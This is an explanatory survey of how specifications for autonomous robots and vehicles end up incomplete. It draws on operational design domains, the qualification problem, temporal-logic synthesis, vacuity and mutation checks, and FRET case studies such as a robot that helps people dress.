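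Koopman and Fratrik's lists cover operating conditions, objects and events, manoeuvres, and faults. Entries include blue stop signs, bouncing drink cans, street festivals, insects smashed on a sensor and a tanker half full of liquid. Entries from different lists can occur together, and designers should either make sure the vehicle handles each combination or declare it outside the vehicle's intended operation. Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because a large fleet will meet them often, as in the example of the fifty warehouse robots that share a gap in their specification.

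Koopman and Fratrik call their lists "almost certainly incomplete". They hope that sharing such lists will prevent accidents from causes that somebody already knew about. They also point out that a vehicle could handle every entry correctly and still be unsafe.

In *Defining the operating environment*, safety guidance from the University of York, Hawkins compares several published lists of operating conditions. Hawkins finds their substantial overlap reassuring but notes that none guarantees completeness. The overlap would be stronger evidence if the lists were independent, but Koopman and Fratrik started from NHTSA's terms, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) notes that an earlier British taxonomy informed ISO 34503. A condition missing from an early list could easily be missing from later lists based on it.

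Very detailed operational design domains (ODDs) can become too large to work with. Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse description that covers the whole environment and adding detail where it affects the vehicle. Operating experience can show where detail is needed, for example when a sensor has trouble in a particular kind of light.

### What a learned component responds to

These lists use human categories such as rain, lorries and pedestrians. Many robots recognise objects with neural networks, which learn from example images and process each image as an array of numbers. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) argues that such a network has its own operating domain, which may differ from the written one. The paper includes a picture in which the image recognition program YOLO v5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. Someone writing an ODD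 would have little reason to list street art as a condition. Fog and rain, which a person would list, may not affect the network in the way they affect people.

Ryan and McDermid expect a team that chooses its training data and tests from the human list to miss safety problems and become falsely confident. They think a more detailed list would close a few more gaps, but possibly with more effort than the benefit justifies. They propose examining the trained network to find where it actually works, translating the result into terms safety engineers can use, and then building monitors and other protections around the gaps. They are unsure whether this is feasible, and each round of retraining could change the network's domain again. Their short position paper makes a plausible case for the mismatch but reports no experiment to show how often it matters.

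*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes a different remedy, keeping the human description and linking the data to it. Developers first turn the ODD into scenarios, each combining the vehicle's own motion, the other moving objects and the surroundings, such as light of at least 500 lux. After removing implausible combinations, they match each scenario to the recorded data that show it. They can then check whether every scenario has data, whether it has enough, and whether the data as a whole represent the ODD without bias. They record more data to fill gaps and remove data they don't need.

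If the ODD listed wet floors, this could reveal that the waste-store robot's network had been trained without images of them. It doesn't solve the street-art problem, because a dataset could pass all three checks without containing any painted walls. Removing data might even make the problem worse, because two images that look interchangeable by their listed attributes may differ in an unlisted way that affects the network's output. Rabe plans to test how well networks perform after this kind of pruning, using standard driving datasets, but has not yet done so.

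### Ships, remote driving and other robots

Researchers have adapted ODDs to other machines by adding factors relevant to each. Rabe's scheme also covers unmanned aircraft and includes their altitude, which changes what the camera sees. Skoglund and colleagues plan an ODD for forestry. For ships, Rødseth and colleagues proposed an "operational envelope", which adds human operators' abilities and the available fallbacks to the usual conditions. Nakashima and colleagues wrote a separate taxonomy for autonomous ships and combined it with a hazard analysis. Tonk and colleagues applied ODDs to remotely driven trains.

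*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work on ships and trains and adapts the ODD to road vehicles that a person can drive over a radio link. In its main example, an automated car reaches a construction site outside its ODD, and a remote driver takes it through. If the link fails halfway, the driver loses control and nothing can reliably bring the car to a safe stop, because its automated system wasn't designed for the site. Someone who checked automated and remote driving separately might miss this danger, because it arises when one takes over from the other.

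Brettin and colleagues propose limiting the ODD of the whole vehicle to conditions in which a dedicated on-board system can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Braking in a straight line may not be enough, since several of the same researchers judged it unsafe in an earlier simulation with another vehicle following on an urban road. Germany's regulation on remote driving requires operators to define where and under what conditions the vehicle may drive, including network coverage, weather, times and traffic. It also requires a minimal risk manoeuvre but doesn't specify the function's design in detail.

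A taxonomy written for roads only partly helps the waste-store team. ISO's environmental branch covers snowfall but has no heading for radiation, which can damage a robot's electronics. The team would probably add one, since radiation is the reason for sending a robot. They are more likely to overlook an ordinary local habit, such as parking a concrete shield in front of the racks.

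## How omissions arise and why a proof does not reveal them

Overlooking a familiar local habit is one of several possible causes of an omission in a specification, and the cause often determines whether a later check can find the omission.

### Where omissions come from

Sometimes the notation cannot express a requirement. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, reports that some formal languages cannot state important kinds of software behaviour, so specifications written in them are incomplete by definition. Plain linear temporal logic, for example, cannot express the 24-hour limit on the waste-store robot's readings. Writers also limit what a specification can express when they choose its variables, for example by including none for water on the floor.

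Writers may also specify only the job they have in mind. Jaffe and Leveson give the example of software that warns an air traffic controller when an aircraft is too low. Its specification is probably incomplete unless it also requires the software to tell the controller when the aircraft is back at a safe height. They also cite an aircraft whose computer raised the landing gear at a test pilot's command while it was standing on the runway. In the waste store, a team focused on the readings might forget that the robot must keep out of people's way, one of the non-mission tasks that hazard analysts look for.

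Engineers leave other things out on purpose to make checking feasible. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, verified a simulated rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store. They assumed that the battery would last and did not simulate it. They also reduced the rover's software to four components, each with a contract stating its assumptions and guarantees. The contract for the component that works out the rover's position guarantees a single estimate, but not that the estimate is accurate. The team trusted this component because it was a well-established package, and concentrated on the part that makes the decisions. But a rover could satisfy all four contracts and still measure radiation in the wrong place.

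Some of the same researchers had earlier found that a model checker could not handle a rover's route-planning requirements on grids larger than 4 × 4. They proved the requirements for a more abstract planner instead, possibly losing some accuracy. VALU3S's *Model-Based Formal Specification and Verification of Robotic Systems*, a guide from a European research project, notes that engineers can rarely check every property on a complete design because memory and running time are limited. A property that holds for one part may still fail for the whole design.

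A description can also become incomplete after it is written. Jaffe and Leveson give the example of an input line connected to a 1200-baud modem. The designers may see no need to specify a response to faster data because none can arrive. If someone later installs a 9600-baud modem, faster data can arrive and the description doesn't cover it. They therefore suggest that software check its assumptions as it runs if a failure would be serious. Luckcuck and colleagues' tool generates runtime monitors from the components' guarantees but not yet from their assumptions. They say that monitoring assumptions would be most useful for conditions in the surroundings.

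An incomplete document can make its own gaps harder to notice. Leveson cites experiments in which people given an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people given none, because they treated the description as complete. Even experts overlooked missing information that they could be expected to know.

### The qualification problem

People also leave out conditions that everybody knows. McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), calls the difficulty of listing them all the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowing boat, a person needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Adding more conditions makes a rule for crossing almost impossible to apply, and someone can always think of another. For the waste-store robot, "drive to B" requires, among other things, an open door, a charged battery, a dry floor, four attached wheels and no pallet in the way.

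McCarthy illustrates the problem with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A solver proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. If the questioner excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter. When the questioner explains the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

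Most people avoid this by assuming that nothing unusual is going on. McCarthy turns that habit into a formal rule, which he calls circumscription. Adapted to the store, it starts from a statement such as

¬∃z prevents(z, driveToB, s) → inB(result(driveToB, s))

where ∃z means "there is some z" and s is the current situation. If nothing prevents the drive to B, the robot will be in B afterwards. The team then lists the obstacles it knows about, such as a shut door. Circumscription adds the conjecture that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. The planning language PDDL makes a similar leap when it treats every unstated fact as false.

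In ordinary logic, which is monotonic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion, but in circumscription it can. If the team learns that water on the floor can stop the robot, and that the floor is wet today, it must withdraw the conclusion that the robot will reach B. McCarthy treats circumscription as a sound inference in puzzles, where everyone accepts the convention, but only as a conjecture in real situations. In Jackson's relation E, S ⊢ R, the symbol ⊢ stands for ordinary, monotonic proof. The claim that E contains every relevant fact about the store is a conjecture in McCarthy's sense, and proving R from E and S doesn't test it.

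McCarthy argues that probabilities don't remove the difficulty, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of bridges and sea monsters, and so never assign those possibilities a probability. He argues from examples and does not prove a theorem. Kartha (2001), in *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem*, is similarly cautious and calls listing every precondition "difficult or impossible". For a robot on a short, fenced track, a list might be good enough in practice, but we could not tell this from the list alone.

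### The waste-store specification in temporal logic

Deleting parts of a small specification one at a time shows which omissions a verification tool can report. Five variables are enough for the waste store:

- o: the door to B is open.
- h: the dose rate at the robot is above the limit.
- a, b and d: the robot is in A, in B, or at the dock.

The surroundings determine o and h, and the robot determines the other three. The specification has one assumption, G o (the door is always open), and three requirements:

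- Movement: G(¬o → (b ↔ X b)). While the door is shut, the robot stays on whichever side of it it is on.
- Visits: G ¬h → (G F a ∧ G F b). If the dose rate never exceeds the limit, the robot keeps returning to both rooms.
- Retreat: G(h → F G d). After a high dose rate, the robot eventually goes to the dock and stays there.

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". The whole specification is that the three requirements hold if the assumption does. A robot can satisfy the specification by starting at the dock, alternating between A and B, and returning to the dock and staying there after the first high dose.

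### Deleting the door assumption

A synthesis tool is software that constructs a controller directly from a specification. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) describes this task as a game in which the environment tries to make the robot violate the specification. A specification is realisable if some controller wins this game against every permitted behaviour of the environment. Satisfiability is a weaker property that requires only that at least one run meets the specification.

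Without G o, the waste-store specification is still satisfiable, because the door may happen to stay open, but it is no longer realisable. The environment can keep the door shut and the dose low, so that the robot must visit B but cannot get in. The tool therefore reports that no controller exists, and it can produce the environment's winning strategy, called a counter-strategy. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014) labels each state of the counter-strategy with the robot goal that it blocks, which here would be the visit to B.

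According to Alur and colleagues, missing environment assumptions are a frequent cause of unrealisable specifications. Their program finds statements that hold throughout the counter-strategy and suggests the negation of each as a possible new assumption. The engineer, or an automatic search, then chooses among them. In the waste store, such a program could suggest G F o (the door keeps reopening), which would make the specification realisable. The robot might then have to wait behind the door while the dose is high, which the retreat requirement permits because F sets no deadline.

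The tool could also suggest the assumption G F h (the dose keeps rising above the limit). This makes the specification realisable too, because the visits requirement applies only if the dose stays low. The robot can then satisfy the specification by staying at the dock forever. An engineer has to decide, without help from the tool, which assumption is true of the store.

In other cases, every convenient assumption is false. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (2021) describes a robot for which no controller exists because a person can always move into its lane. The designers could assume that the person never does this, but the proof would then depend on an assumption they know is false. The tool reports when no controller exists, but it would not report the false assumption in E.

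*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) gives an example of a missing assumption that would be obvious to a person. The team assumed that the forklift's hardware would acknowledge a lift only when the controller was expecting it. The specification was still unrealisable because the simulated environment acknowledged the same lift twice in a row. The team found this hard to trace, partly because the program generated to explore the counter-strategy was too large to compile.

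A controller might also satisfy a specification by making an assumption false, because the specification then requires nothing more of it. If the waste-store robot could knock away the wedge that holds the door open, doing so would make G o false, and the robot would no longer have to patrol. *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (2023) uses a form of synthesis that forbids a related strategy, in which the robot stops the environment from reaching its own goals.

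### Deleting the retreat requirement

If the team forgets the retreat requirement, the specification stays realisable. Every controller that met all three requirements also meets the remaining two, so every earlier proof still holds. Other controllers now meet the specification too, including one that keeps patrolling in radiation until its electronics fail. A synthesis tool may return either kind without a warning, and a model checker will pass either kind if an engineer has already written it.

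Removing an assumption gives the robot more situations to deal with, while removing a requirement gives it less to do. The effects are opposite because assumptions and requirements are on opposite sides of an implication. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) makes a similar division between debugging methods. Some explain why a specification is unrealisable, and others search a realisable one for missing requirements or excessive assumptions.

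One of Ehlers and Raman's checks is to remove each assumption in turn and test whether the specification is still realisable. If it is, the assumption may be left over from a requirement that the team dropped or wrote badly. Suppose the waste-store specification had also assumed that no other machine blocks the dock. Without the retreat requirement, the robot as specified never needs to return to the dock, so the check would flag the assumption and might lead someone to ask what it was for. But the specification would contain that assumption only if somebody had once thought about the robot's return. Ehlers and Raman say that their tools cannot detect an engineer's misunderstanding of what the system is for.

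They also point out that engineers can compare the specification with an existing robot. When the robot's behavior doesn't match the specification, an engineer can examine the run and decide which is wrong. This helps if the robot retreats more slowly than the specification requires. But if neither the robot nor the specification accounts for the dose, there is no mismatch to investigate.

### Deleting the wet floor

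The five variables do not include the state of the floor. Suppose that in one run the floor is dry, and the robot visits A and B and returns safely. In a second run, it makes the same trip at the same times, but the floor in A is wet and the robot slides into a rack of drums. At every moment, a, b, d, o and h have the same values in both runs, so no formula over these variables can be true of the first run and false of the second.

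Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, state the general condition. They define a task T as the set of complete runs that count as success. A view c, which they call a condenser, keeps only some of the information in each run. Here it keeps the values of the five variables. Then c(T) is the set of all views of successful runs, and c⁻¹(c(T)) is the set of all runs, successful or not, that look like a successful one. A formula that uses only the information in c can express T only if

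c⁻¹(c(T)) = T

In other words, no failed run may look like a successful one. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Let T be the set of safe runs. The dry run w is in T and the wet run v is not, but c(w) = c(v).
2. Suppose some formula φ over the five variables is true of exactly the runs in T. Then φ is true of w.
3. Whether φ is true of a run depends only on the run's view, and v has the same view as w, so φ is true of v as well.
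4. That would put v in T, which contradicts step 1. So φ does not exist.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because some tasks meet it and still have no formula in linear temporal logic.

Sakçak and colleagues prove the result for three views: the robot's true states, its actions and sensor readings, and the set of states it could be in given what it has sensed. In one example, a robot must visit cell 1 of a ten-cell corridor. It can move left or right, has no sensors and may start in any cell. The formula F x₁, where x₁ means "the robot is in cell 1", expresses the task in terms of true states, but no formula expresses it in terms of actions and readings. If one robot starts in cell 1, another starts in cell 2, and both only move right, the first has succeeded and the second never will, even though their actions are the same.

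The wet floor raises the same problem as the corridor example. Adding a variable for water lets the team write a rule about wet floors, and a model checker can then test the robot's design against that rule. But if the robot has no moisture sensor or other way to detect water, neither its controller nor its monitor can use the rule directly.

The team can also change the task. If the specification has a variable for speed, the team can require the robot to drive slowly everywhere. This rules out some runs that would be safe on a dry floor, but it could prevent skids even if the specification doesn't mention water. Safety margins often protect people from conditions that nobody listed, but nobody can tell whether a margin is large enough without knowing the condition.

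### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

A proof can also succeed because the situation its specification describes never arises. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi's *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* (2003) gives the example "every request is eventually granted", which is true of any system in which nobody makes a request. Logicians call such a proof vacuous.

A program can detect a vacuous pass by replacing part of the formula and checking again. Suppose all the drums in the waste-store model are sound, so the dose never exceeds the limit. The model satisfies the retreat requirement, G(h → F G d). The program then replaces F G d with "false", which gives G(h → false). This formula requires that the dose is never high, and the model satisfies it too. The original proof therefore did not depend on whether the robot travels to the dock.

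Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. If one engineer assumes that the door is always open and another that staff shut it every evening, no run satisfies both assumptions, so every controller passes. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb, 2025) describes a way to detect such contradictions in programs written in Dafny, a language that combines code with proofs. The method also flags redundant parts of a specification and code that the specification doesn't constrain. On a large collection of real Dafny code, it produced useful warnings for a reasonable amount of extra computing time.

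Some defects can be found without a model of the robot. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* deals with specifications that are vacuous in every system because a simpler formula means the same thing. For example, F b adds nothing to a specification that already contains G F b. The redundant part may be harmless, or it may be a mistake by someone who meant to write a stricter rule.

Vacuity checks find conditions that the specification mentions but the model never produces. They would not reveal the missing retreat requirement or the wet floor, which aren't in the specification at all. They also raise false alarms. For example, a rule that the robot must stop after hitting a rack is vacuous if the robot never hits one, which is what its designers want. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users value many vacuity warnings but regard others as meaningless.

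### Changing the system to test the specification

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) points out that vacuity checks alter the specification, while coverage checks alter the system. A coverage tool makes a small change, called a mutation, to a verified model and repeats the proof. If the proof fails, the specification constrains the part that changed. If it still succeeds, that part may be able to behave wrongly without violating the specification.

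A coverage check can reveal the missing retreat requirement. Suppose the controller sends the robot to the dock after a high dose, but the specification no longer requires it. The tool changes the model so that the robot leaves the dock again and continues patrolling. The proof still succeeds, so the coverage report lists the retreat as unconstrained. An engineer can then add the requirement.

However, the method can only mutate a retreat that the controller already has. Chockler and colleagues warn that behaviour missing from a specification has probably escaped the designer too, since the same person often writes the specification and designs the system. If neither the controller nor the specification deals with high doses, there is no retreat to mutate, and the report may show full coverage despite the omission.

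They also found that some mutations need a different test. Removing behaviour from a model can't break a requirement about all runs, because the remaining runs already satisfied it. They therefore check whether the requirement has become vacuous. For example, if the tool removes every state with a high dose, the retreat requirement still holds, but nothing triggers it any more. This shows that the requirement refers to the removed states.

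Similar checks exist for programs. *MutDafny* (2025) gives an example in which deleting one "if" block makes a Dafny program always return an empty list, yet the program still passes verification. *SpecRL* (2026) scores specifications by having a language model propose wrong outputs and counting how many the specification rejects. One weak specification in the paper, for a function called Max, requires only that the result is not negative, so it would accept 5 as the maximum of 3 and 7. But an output counts as wrong only if it differs from what the existing program returns, so the score can't reveal a mistake that the program and the specification share.

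Mutation testing is harder to apply usefully to robots than to ordinary software. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) found that standard changes to program code work poorly because they do not account for the robot's sensors, motors and physical limits. Changes designed for robots gave more informative results in a pick-and-place task. The paper also proposes "physical mutants", deliberate changes to the real workplace such as a slightly misaligned fixture, a shifted load, an uneven belt speed or a blocked sensor.

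A physical mutant can expose a condition for which the specification has no variable. For example, someone who pours water on the waste-store floor will see the robot skid even if the specification doesn't mention wet floors. But someone has to think of pouring the water, and the paper acknowledges that a complete set of mutations would be hard to define. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites a finding that, for whole simulated systems, there is not yet a method for judging whether a set of tests catches enough mutations.

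### Checklists for control software

Vacuity and coverage checks start from what the team has written or built. Another approach uses general knowledge about how control software fails. *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) presents a set of criteria for finding errors in requirements. According to Leveson, the set grew from 26 criteria to nearly 60 by 2000, and many of the additions concern how people interact with the software.

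The criteria treat software as a state machine that reads sensors and sends commands. Three of them concern robustness and in effect apply the test for internal completeness to each state of the software. Heimdahl and Leveson (1996) automated checks for missing and conflicting responses in RSML, a language that Leveson's group developed while specifying a collision avoidance system for airliners. Leveson cautions that the three robustness criteria ensure that the software always has a next step, but not that the specification includes every assumption about the environment.

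Other criteria draw on past accidents and on the usual parts of a control system. Applied to the waste store, they raise questions like these:

| What the specification should cover | Question for the waste-store team |
|---|---|
| Use of every sensor input | The robot has a bumper switch, so which rule uses its signal? |
| Start-up and shutdown | If the battery dies in B and someone restarts the robot there, which room does the software start from? |
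| Permitted outputs that the software never produces | The robot can send "door shut", so why does no rule send it? |
| Feedback | After a command to stop, how does the software confirm that the robot has stopped? |
| Reversible behaviour | After a high dose sends the robot to the dock, what allows it to resume? |

The question about start-up is especially important because Leveson reports that most accidents happen during start-up, shutdown or a change of operating mode. The patrol formulas above don't cover any of these.

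Jaffe and Leveson also require that an output occur when its trigger does and not otherwise. "Send an alarm when the dose is high" is therefore incomplete, because a robot could satisfy it by sending alarms all day, which staff would soon ignore.

The evidence for the criteria comes largely from their developers. Leveson reports that trials on American and Japanese spacecraft systems indicated that the criteria help find information engineers commonly omit. Engineers in industry also found them very useful, but hard to apply as a checklist. Her group therefore designed a specification language that builds many of the criteria into its notation, so that a tool can check them or a reviewer can see the gaps more easily.

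The criteria can reveal a missing response to a known signal, or the omission of some general needs that apply to almost any control system. They don't mention wet floors, but the question about feedback may still help with them. If the software compares where the robot should have stopped with where it did stop, and halts when the two differ, it can respond to a skid without knowing the cause. It won't respond to contamination on the wheels, because that doesn't change how the robot moves.

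## What writing requirements formally brings to light

Engineers apply vacuity checks, coverage checks and checklists to an existing specification. They can also find omissions earlier, while translating the requirements from English into logic, because a formula needs details that an English sentence can omit. The evidence for this comes mainly from case reports, in which a team formalises the requirements for one system and describes the problems it met.

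### A robot that helps people dress

*Plenty to FRET About* gives an unusually detailed account of writing requirements formally for a robot that helps a person dress. The robot finds a garment, prepares it, approaches the person, guides their arm into it and completes the task. An earlier hazard analysis had looked for human errors, both at particular stages of dressing and at any stage, and for ways the robot could go wrong. Some of the same researchers had used the results to write 146 requirements in ordinary English. The new study rewrote all of them in FRET's structured English.

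Before the translation began, an expert on the dressing robot reviewed the 146 requirements and explained their background. Two researchers then wrote the formal versions, and the dressing expert and a FRET expert checked every one. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the dressing expert about unclear requirements. The team produced 117 distinct formal requirements.

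### Splitting and merging requirements

The team dropped none of the 146 requirements. It split those that combined several duties and merged those that translated to the same formal sentence, which left fewer than 146 in total.

Requirement S17 deals with a person who obstructs the robot's path. The hazard analysis recommended tracking the person's position, alerting them at a defined boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop. The team split this into three requirements:

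- S17_a: if there is a potential collision, the robot pauses and reminds the person to keep still.
- S17_b: the robot tracks the person and alerts them if they move outside its operating range.
- S17_c: if the robot detects a risk of collision with the person, it makes an emergency stop.

The split removes the choice that "and/or" left open and lets engineers check each duty separately. It also makes it easier to see that S17_a calls for a pause and S17_c for an emergency stop in what sound like the same circumstances, so someone has to decide how the robot should choose between them.

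Requirement S11 came from a different stage of dressing, when the person gets in the way of the robot's gripper. The recommendation was that the robot pause if the person moves while close to it. The team gave S11 and S17_a the same formal sentence:

When potentialCollisionDetected Robot shall immediately satisfy trajectoryPaused & userReminderIssued

The team counted this formal sentence once but kept both records so that engineers can trace each record to its hazard. However, the sentence is weaker than the original S11 in one respect, because it applies only when the robot has detected a potential collision, while S11 applied whenever a person moved close to the robot. If the robot misses the movement, it may carry on.

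Merging another pair of requirements lost more. C05_a required the robot to listen for the person's speech while giving spoken feedback, and C05_b required it to stop the feedback when the person speaks. Both became a rule that the feedback stops once the robot detects speech. The team acknowledges that this translation drops the duty to listen. A robot with its microphone switched off never detects speech, so it satisfies the rule vacuously. The team advises engineers to compare the original wording and hazards before treating two requirements with identical formulas as equivalent.

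### Putting numbers on vague words

FRET's timing and probability fields prompted the team to replace several vague expressions with something more definite:

| Original wording | Formal version | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Take corrective action "in a timely manner" (R103) | Within 30 seconds | Whether 30 seconds is soon enough for every fault |
| Detect potential collisions with "a high level of accuracy" (S07_a) | With probability at least 0.9 | Whether the missed collisions are acceptable |
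| Stop "immediately" after losing track of the person (S04_a) | At the same time step | How long the physical robot takes to stop |
| Complete the task only when "performed correctly" (R77) | correct_dressing_performed comes before dressing_complete | What counts as correct |
| "Respond appropriately" if the garment can't be moved (R61) | Pause, then notify the person and request "appropriate" input before continuing | What input is appropriate |

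The numbers in the requirements came from the dressing expert's experience with laboratory experiments. "Timely" became 30 seconds in R94 and R103 but five ticks of the model's clock in R69, so the same word had covered different time limits. FRET can't determine the right limit, but another expert can dispute a limit once it is written as a number.

The 0.9 in S07_a is one number worth disputing. A robot that only just meets the requirement misses one potential collision in ten on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in ten potential collisions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, which couldn't be calculated from the phrase "a high level of accuracy". If the detections in S07_a are the ones that trigger the pause in S17_a, the robot doesn't have to pause for the potential collisions it misses.

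Formal versions can also settle a question without the writer noticing. If c means that corrective action is required and a means that the robot has applied it, the formula for R103 is

G((¬c ∧ X c) → X F≤30 a) ∧ (c → F≤30 a)

The part after the middle ∧ covers a need that exists at the start, and the part before it covers a need that arises later. The 30 seconds run from the moment the need arises, because the FRET sentence begins with "upon". If the need persists after the first correction, the formula doesn't require a second attempt. With "whenever", which Mavridou and colleagues added to FRET, the limit would keep applying while the need lasted. It is unclear from the original English which was intended.

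Some vague words remained in variable names. FRET treats correct_dressing_performed as true or false and doesn't require the writer to define it. In discussions with the expert, the team found that "valid", "accurate", "correct" and "safe" had slightly different meanings and that some depended on others. For example, a correct value also had to be valid and accurate. FRET has no way to record these dependencies.

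Time limits also remained rare. Of the 117 requirements, 44 use "immediately" and 38 use "before", but only ten use "within". In FRET, "immediately" refers to a step of the model's clock, so it places no limit on the delay in a physical robot. Another four requirements, all about communication and decision support, specify no timing, so they default to "eventually".

### Conflicts and missing assumptions

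The team also used FRET to check whether the requirements were realisable, that is, whether any controller could meet them all. The team checked six categories of requirements separately, and FRET divided each into groups of related requirements.

In the safety category, four groups of requirements were unrealisable because of violations at the first moment of a run. The checking program crashed on another group and timed out on two more. The category for the team's capabilities and authority had three errors at the first moment and several timeouts, and two other categories had similar errors. The researchers concluded that the requirements don't specify enough about the robot's starting state, and left fixing this for future work.

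R77 can illustrate how such an error arises. The requirement fails at once if a run begins with dressing already marked complete. A reader would assume that dressing hasn't started yet, but a checking program examines every starting state the specification allows. A run could begin this way in practice if someone restarted the software after a fault, which is the kind of start-up problem Leveson's criteria are meant to catch.

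The check also found a direct conflict between two requirements about spoken commands:

- C02_a: whenever a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot must confirm it immediately.
- S02: whenever a spoken command is incomplete, the robot must use more than one means of communication before confirming it.

When a command is both risky and incomplete, C02_a requires confirmation at that moment, which leaves no earlier moment for the step that S02 requires. C02_a conflicts with S03_b in the same way when there is overpowering background noise. Each requirement is sensible by itself, and a reader could easily approve all three.

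The proposed repair changes C02_a so that, for an ambiguous or risky command, the robot must use several means of communication before confirming it. But in FRET, a "before" requirement also holds if the later event never happens. A robot that never confirms such commands would therefore satisfy the repaired C02_a, whereas the original required confirmation. Unless another requirement restores that duty, the repair removes it from the specification. The team repeated the realisability check after the change but didn't report the result, so it is unclear whether the repair resolved the conflict.

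The lack of other reported conflicts isn't strong evidence that there are none. The crash and the timeouts weaken that evidence, and so does checking each category separately, which could not reveal a conflict between, say, a safety requirement and a communication requirement. FRET also ignores probabilities when it checks realisability, so it treated the "more than 0.9" in S02 as "always".

### When omissions surfaced in other projects

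In the dressing study, the translation exposed vagueness and the realisability check exposed conflicts and missing assumptions. Other projects found omissions at different stages.

*Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (Bourbouh, Farrell et al., 2021) describes the design of a rover that inspects hot spots on an indoor grid. The team began with a hazard analysis, which identified 25 hazards, and wrote 28 requirements. The analysis led them to add a component called MapValidator, which checks that the rover's starting point, its charger, the obstacles and the hot spots are all in different places. It also checks that the starting point recognised by the vision system is the one the designers chose. Before writing any requirement in FRET, the team had already discovered that the original design lacked these checks.

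When the team translated the requirements, sentences that had looked straightforward raised many questions about their exact meaning, though the paper gives no count. The team found a different kind of gap at the proof stage. It had no model of the vision system, so it could not prove that the rover never hits an obstacle, only that the planned routes avoid known obstacles. The proofs also depend on the rover having accurate information about its position, which the team said would need physical testing.

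The debris-removal project, by contrast, started with a system that was almost finished. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) studied a robotic arm designed to grip the nozzle of a spent rocket stage and pull the stage closer. An earlier study of the software had produced three key requirements. The team expanded these to 20 by looking at the whole system.

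Proving the software correct exposed an assumption missing from the list. The software simplifies the camera's three-dimensional image by dividing space into small cubes, and the proof required the cubes' size to be greater than zero. The team also had to deal with a step that removes distant points, because it could remove every point, violating the requirement that the image is never empty. In the model used for the proof, the team had this step return the original image when that happened. This satisfies the requirement, but every point returned is one that the step was meant to remove. A requirement that the image contain points on the nozzle would have been closer to what the robot needs.

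Two more gaps appeared only when the team ran monitors on data from a physical test rig. The requirements called for a pull of 0.3 to 0.5 cm and a grip of 180 newtons. The simulated robot could meet both, but the real arm's safety mode shortened the pull, and the gripper couldn't always reach 180 newtons, its maximum. The team changed the requirements to 0.2 to 0.5 cm and 100 to 180 newtons, based on experiments and similar cases. Changing a requirement to suit the hardware is safe only if the weaker requirement still achieves its purpose. In a separate test at 40 newtons, for example, the nozzle slipped out of the gripper.

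The team never tested the requirement that the target be motionless. They held the target still in the simulation and gave it no initial velocity on the test rig, so the setup guaranteed that the requirement was met. The paper notes that a system in orbit would need a way to determine whether the target was moving. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites the project to illustrate both the value and the difficulty of verifying a robot after building it. Testing a built robot can reveal physical limits that nobody wrote down, but by then some design choices are hard to change.

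The industrial designers supplied only 14 of the 42 requirements for the aircraft engine controller. Farrell and colleagues derived the rest by talking to experts and studying 20 test cases. In a lung ventilator project, however, the same researchers could express only 121 of 142 requirements in FRET. A proof based on the formal set leaves out the other 21, so engineers have to track them separately.

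### Formalising requirements from published papers

Researchers have also formalised requirements from the literature, where they often can't ask the original engineers what a sentence means. In *Robotics: A New Mission for FRET Requirements*, presented at the 2024 NASA Formal Methods Symposium, Vázquez and colleagues used FRET to write the mission patterns that Menghi and colleagues had catalogued for mobile robots, and added patterns from their own literature review. This work revealed missing patterns rather than omissions in the design of a particular robot. *Plenty to FRET About* points out that the patterns in the larger catalogue still don't explicitly include the human member of a team.

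In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) tested that catalogue on 116 requirements from 14 publications about space missions. They added five patterns, including ones for staying inside a perimeter and moving through mission phases. The original wording often left out timing, which the researchers mostly inferred from their understanding of the mission.

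Some of the formal translations don't match the original requirements. One requirement is that a Mars lander deploy its parachute once it has reached a safe speed, but the formal condition mentions only distance. A lander that was close enough but too fast would still have to deploy its parachute. Another requirement is that small satellites stay inside a two-metre cube on the International Space Station. The formal version requires x, y and z to be less than 2 but sets no lower limits, so a satellite at x = −3 would comply. An engineer who knew the mission might catch both mistakes quickly, because the formal version is explicit enough to compare with the original.

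### How far the case reports can be trusted

The strongest findings are those that a reader can check. The dressing team has published its requirements, and the wording of C02_a and S02 is enough to show that they conflict, without a control group. The study can't show whether the conflict would ever have harmed anyone.

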